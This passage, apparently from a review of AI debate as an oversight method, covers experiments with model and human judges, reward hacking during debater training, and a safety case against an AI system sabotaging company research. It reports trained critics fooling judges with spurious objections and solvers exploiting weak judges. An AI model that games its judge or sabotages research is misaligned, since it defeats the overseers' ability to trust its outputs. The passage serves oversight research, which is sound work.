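where *p* is the share of solutions that are correct and *q* the share that the judge accepts. The correlation is zero when *H* equals *F*, which is also when the judge has stopped tracking the truth. Kenton's group define reward hacking as a fall in this correlation over the course of training. Researchers could plot the same curve for human judges by showing them a model's answers from different stages of its training.

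### What training does to debaters

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers use weaker language models as judges. A 2023 attempt to train debaters this way found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that a model judge became more accurate as the debaters trained. Both studies used questions from the QuALITY reading test and made debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time.

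Debate helps less reliably when nothing is hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested untrained debaters on mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, and found smaller gains over consultancy than in the experiments with hidden stories. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when such gains appear. In its experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

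*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) also reports how often the judge had checked the claims for itself when its verdict was right. The gain in the table is the improvement over consultancy in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers.

| Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
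|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate didn't help the two judges that checked less once a critic joined in. One programming problem where debate helped was to build a tree with a given total size. The answer rejected totals that were too small, but its threshold was too low. The critic gave an example in which the program would attempt a total of 3 although the smallest possible total was 5. The judge worked through the example and correctly rejected the answer. In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge dismissed the objection, writing incorrectly that the program treated this as a special case.

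There are only five pairs of models, and in the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. So the table can't show that the lack of checking was the cause. But human judges might also check less when there is a critic, because they assume the critic has done it for them, so researchers could record how often judges open a source or work through an example, with and without a critic.

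None of these five debaters had trained to win, unlike those in Kenton's 2026 experiment, where the effect of debate became clearer as training went on. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The two-point gain is small, but after the peak, accuracy declined without a critic and stayed nearly level with one. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

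Reward hacking started sooner with a weaker judge, but adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic compensated for this. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky's group. The two results are compatible if rebuttals matter mainly once debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

Training can also go wrong in a way that the solver's accuracy doesn't reveal. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained did something similar until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, which is sometimes too few to explain a subtle error.

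### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Rahman's and Carro's experiments, which tested both people and models as judges, give little reason to assume that models fail in the same way as people. If they did, researchers could find most human weaknesses without recruiting anyone. Rahman and colleagues report that people were right 70.1% of the time, models with human-like personas 78.5%, and models without personas 69.8%. In Carro's experiments, people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker models did not.

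The questions may explain part of the disagreement. Rahman's claims were about COVID-19, which is covered extensively in models' training data, so the models may have already learned many of the answers. Carro's were about little-known technology. The judges also differed in ability. Whatever the cause, researchers who tested only models would have overestimated how well people judge in one experiment and underestimated it in the other.

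Even matching people's average accuracy wouldn't be enough to make a model a good substitute for them. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 70% of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will then be right on 70% of the questions the person gets wrong. A debater trained against this model will learn the model's weaknesses, and most of its tricks may not work on people. The training also won't reveal tricks that work only on people.

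The manipulated debates that Liu's group selected because they worked on a model also shifted people's verdicts, which is some evidence that the same manipulations work on both. But the group never showed people the versions that failed on models, so those might have worked just as well.

A better test would train debaters against a model judge until its verdicts become unreliable. Researchers would save the debaters at several stages of training and show people debates from each stage. If people and the model become less sensitive to the truth together, the model is a useful early warning. If people remain accurate, the debaters have probably learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the model. To search for human weaknesses directly, researchers could train debaters against a model that predicts human verdicts, then test the winning arguments on new human judges.

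### From an error rate to a safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Their argument has four claims. First, training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. Second, a system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. Third, this share stays below some limit ε while the company uses the system and keeps training it. Fourth, errors at the rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

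Human judges matter most for the second claim. Buhl's group assume that human judges, or a model imitating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach a judge. They limit the system to research questions without value judgments, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases on those questions. In debates that narrow round by round, the judge decides only the small disputes left at the end, which the debaters help choose. Most experiments with human judges have instead measured accuracy on whole debates about questions that the researchers chose.

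The number of verdicts limits how low an error rate an experiment can establish. Suppose *n* independent verdicts contain no errors. The highest error rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 correct verdicts in a row, the true error rate could still be 1%.

| Independent verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
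| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 36 | about 16% |

The last row shows the 12% error rate of Khan's judges, the lowest in any debate experiment with people. A safety case that needs ε to be 1% can't rely on verdicts like these. Reusing questions weakens the bound further. If ten judges each decide the same 30 questions, and verdicts on a question are as similar as in the detective stories, the 300 verdicts carry only as much information as about 138 independent ones. Even with no errors, the bound rises from 1% to 2.2%.

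A low error rate on randomly chosen disputes also offers little protection against a debater that can choose among them. If each of 100 false claims has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

An experiment can account for such a debater by counting questions instead of verdicts. Researchers would give a trained debater a fixed number of attempts to find a winning argument for the false answer to each of 300 questions. For each question, they would then show its best argument and the honest side's replies to nine new judges, and record a failure if most of them chose the false answer. This would take 2,700 verdicts. If there were no failures, the debater could find a reliably winning argument on at most 1% of such questions. For arguments that fool only 60% of people, the bound would be about 1.4%, because a majority of nine judges would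 be fooled only 73% of the time.

This bound holds only for the debater, rules and number of attempts tested, so a more capable model would need a new test. UK AISI hopes to rely less on such tests by using protocols that assume people are wrong on some unknown share ε of questions. Such a protocol would check whether errors on that share could reverse the final answer and, if so, report the result as uncertain. Experiments would still have to show that ε is small enough for the protocol to give an answer most of the time.
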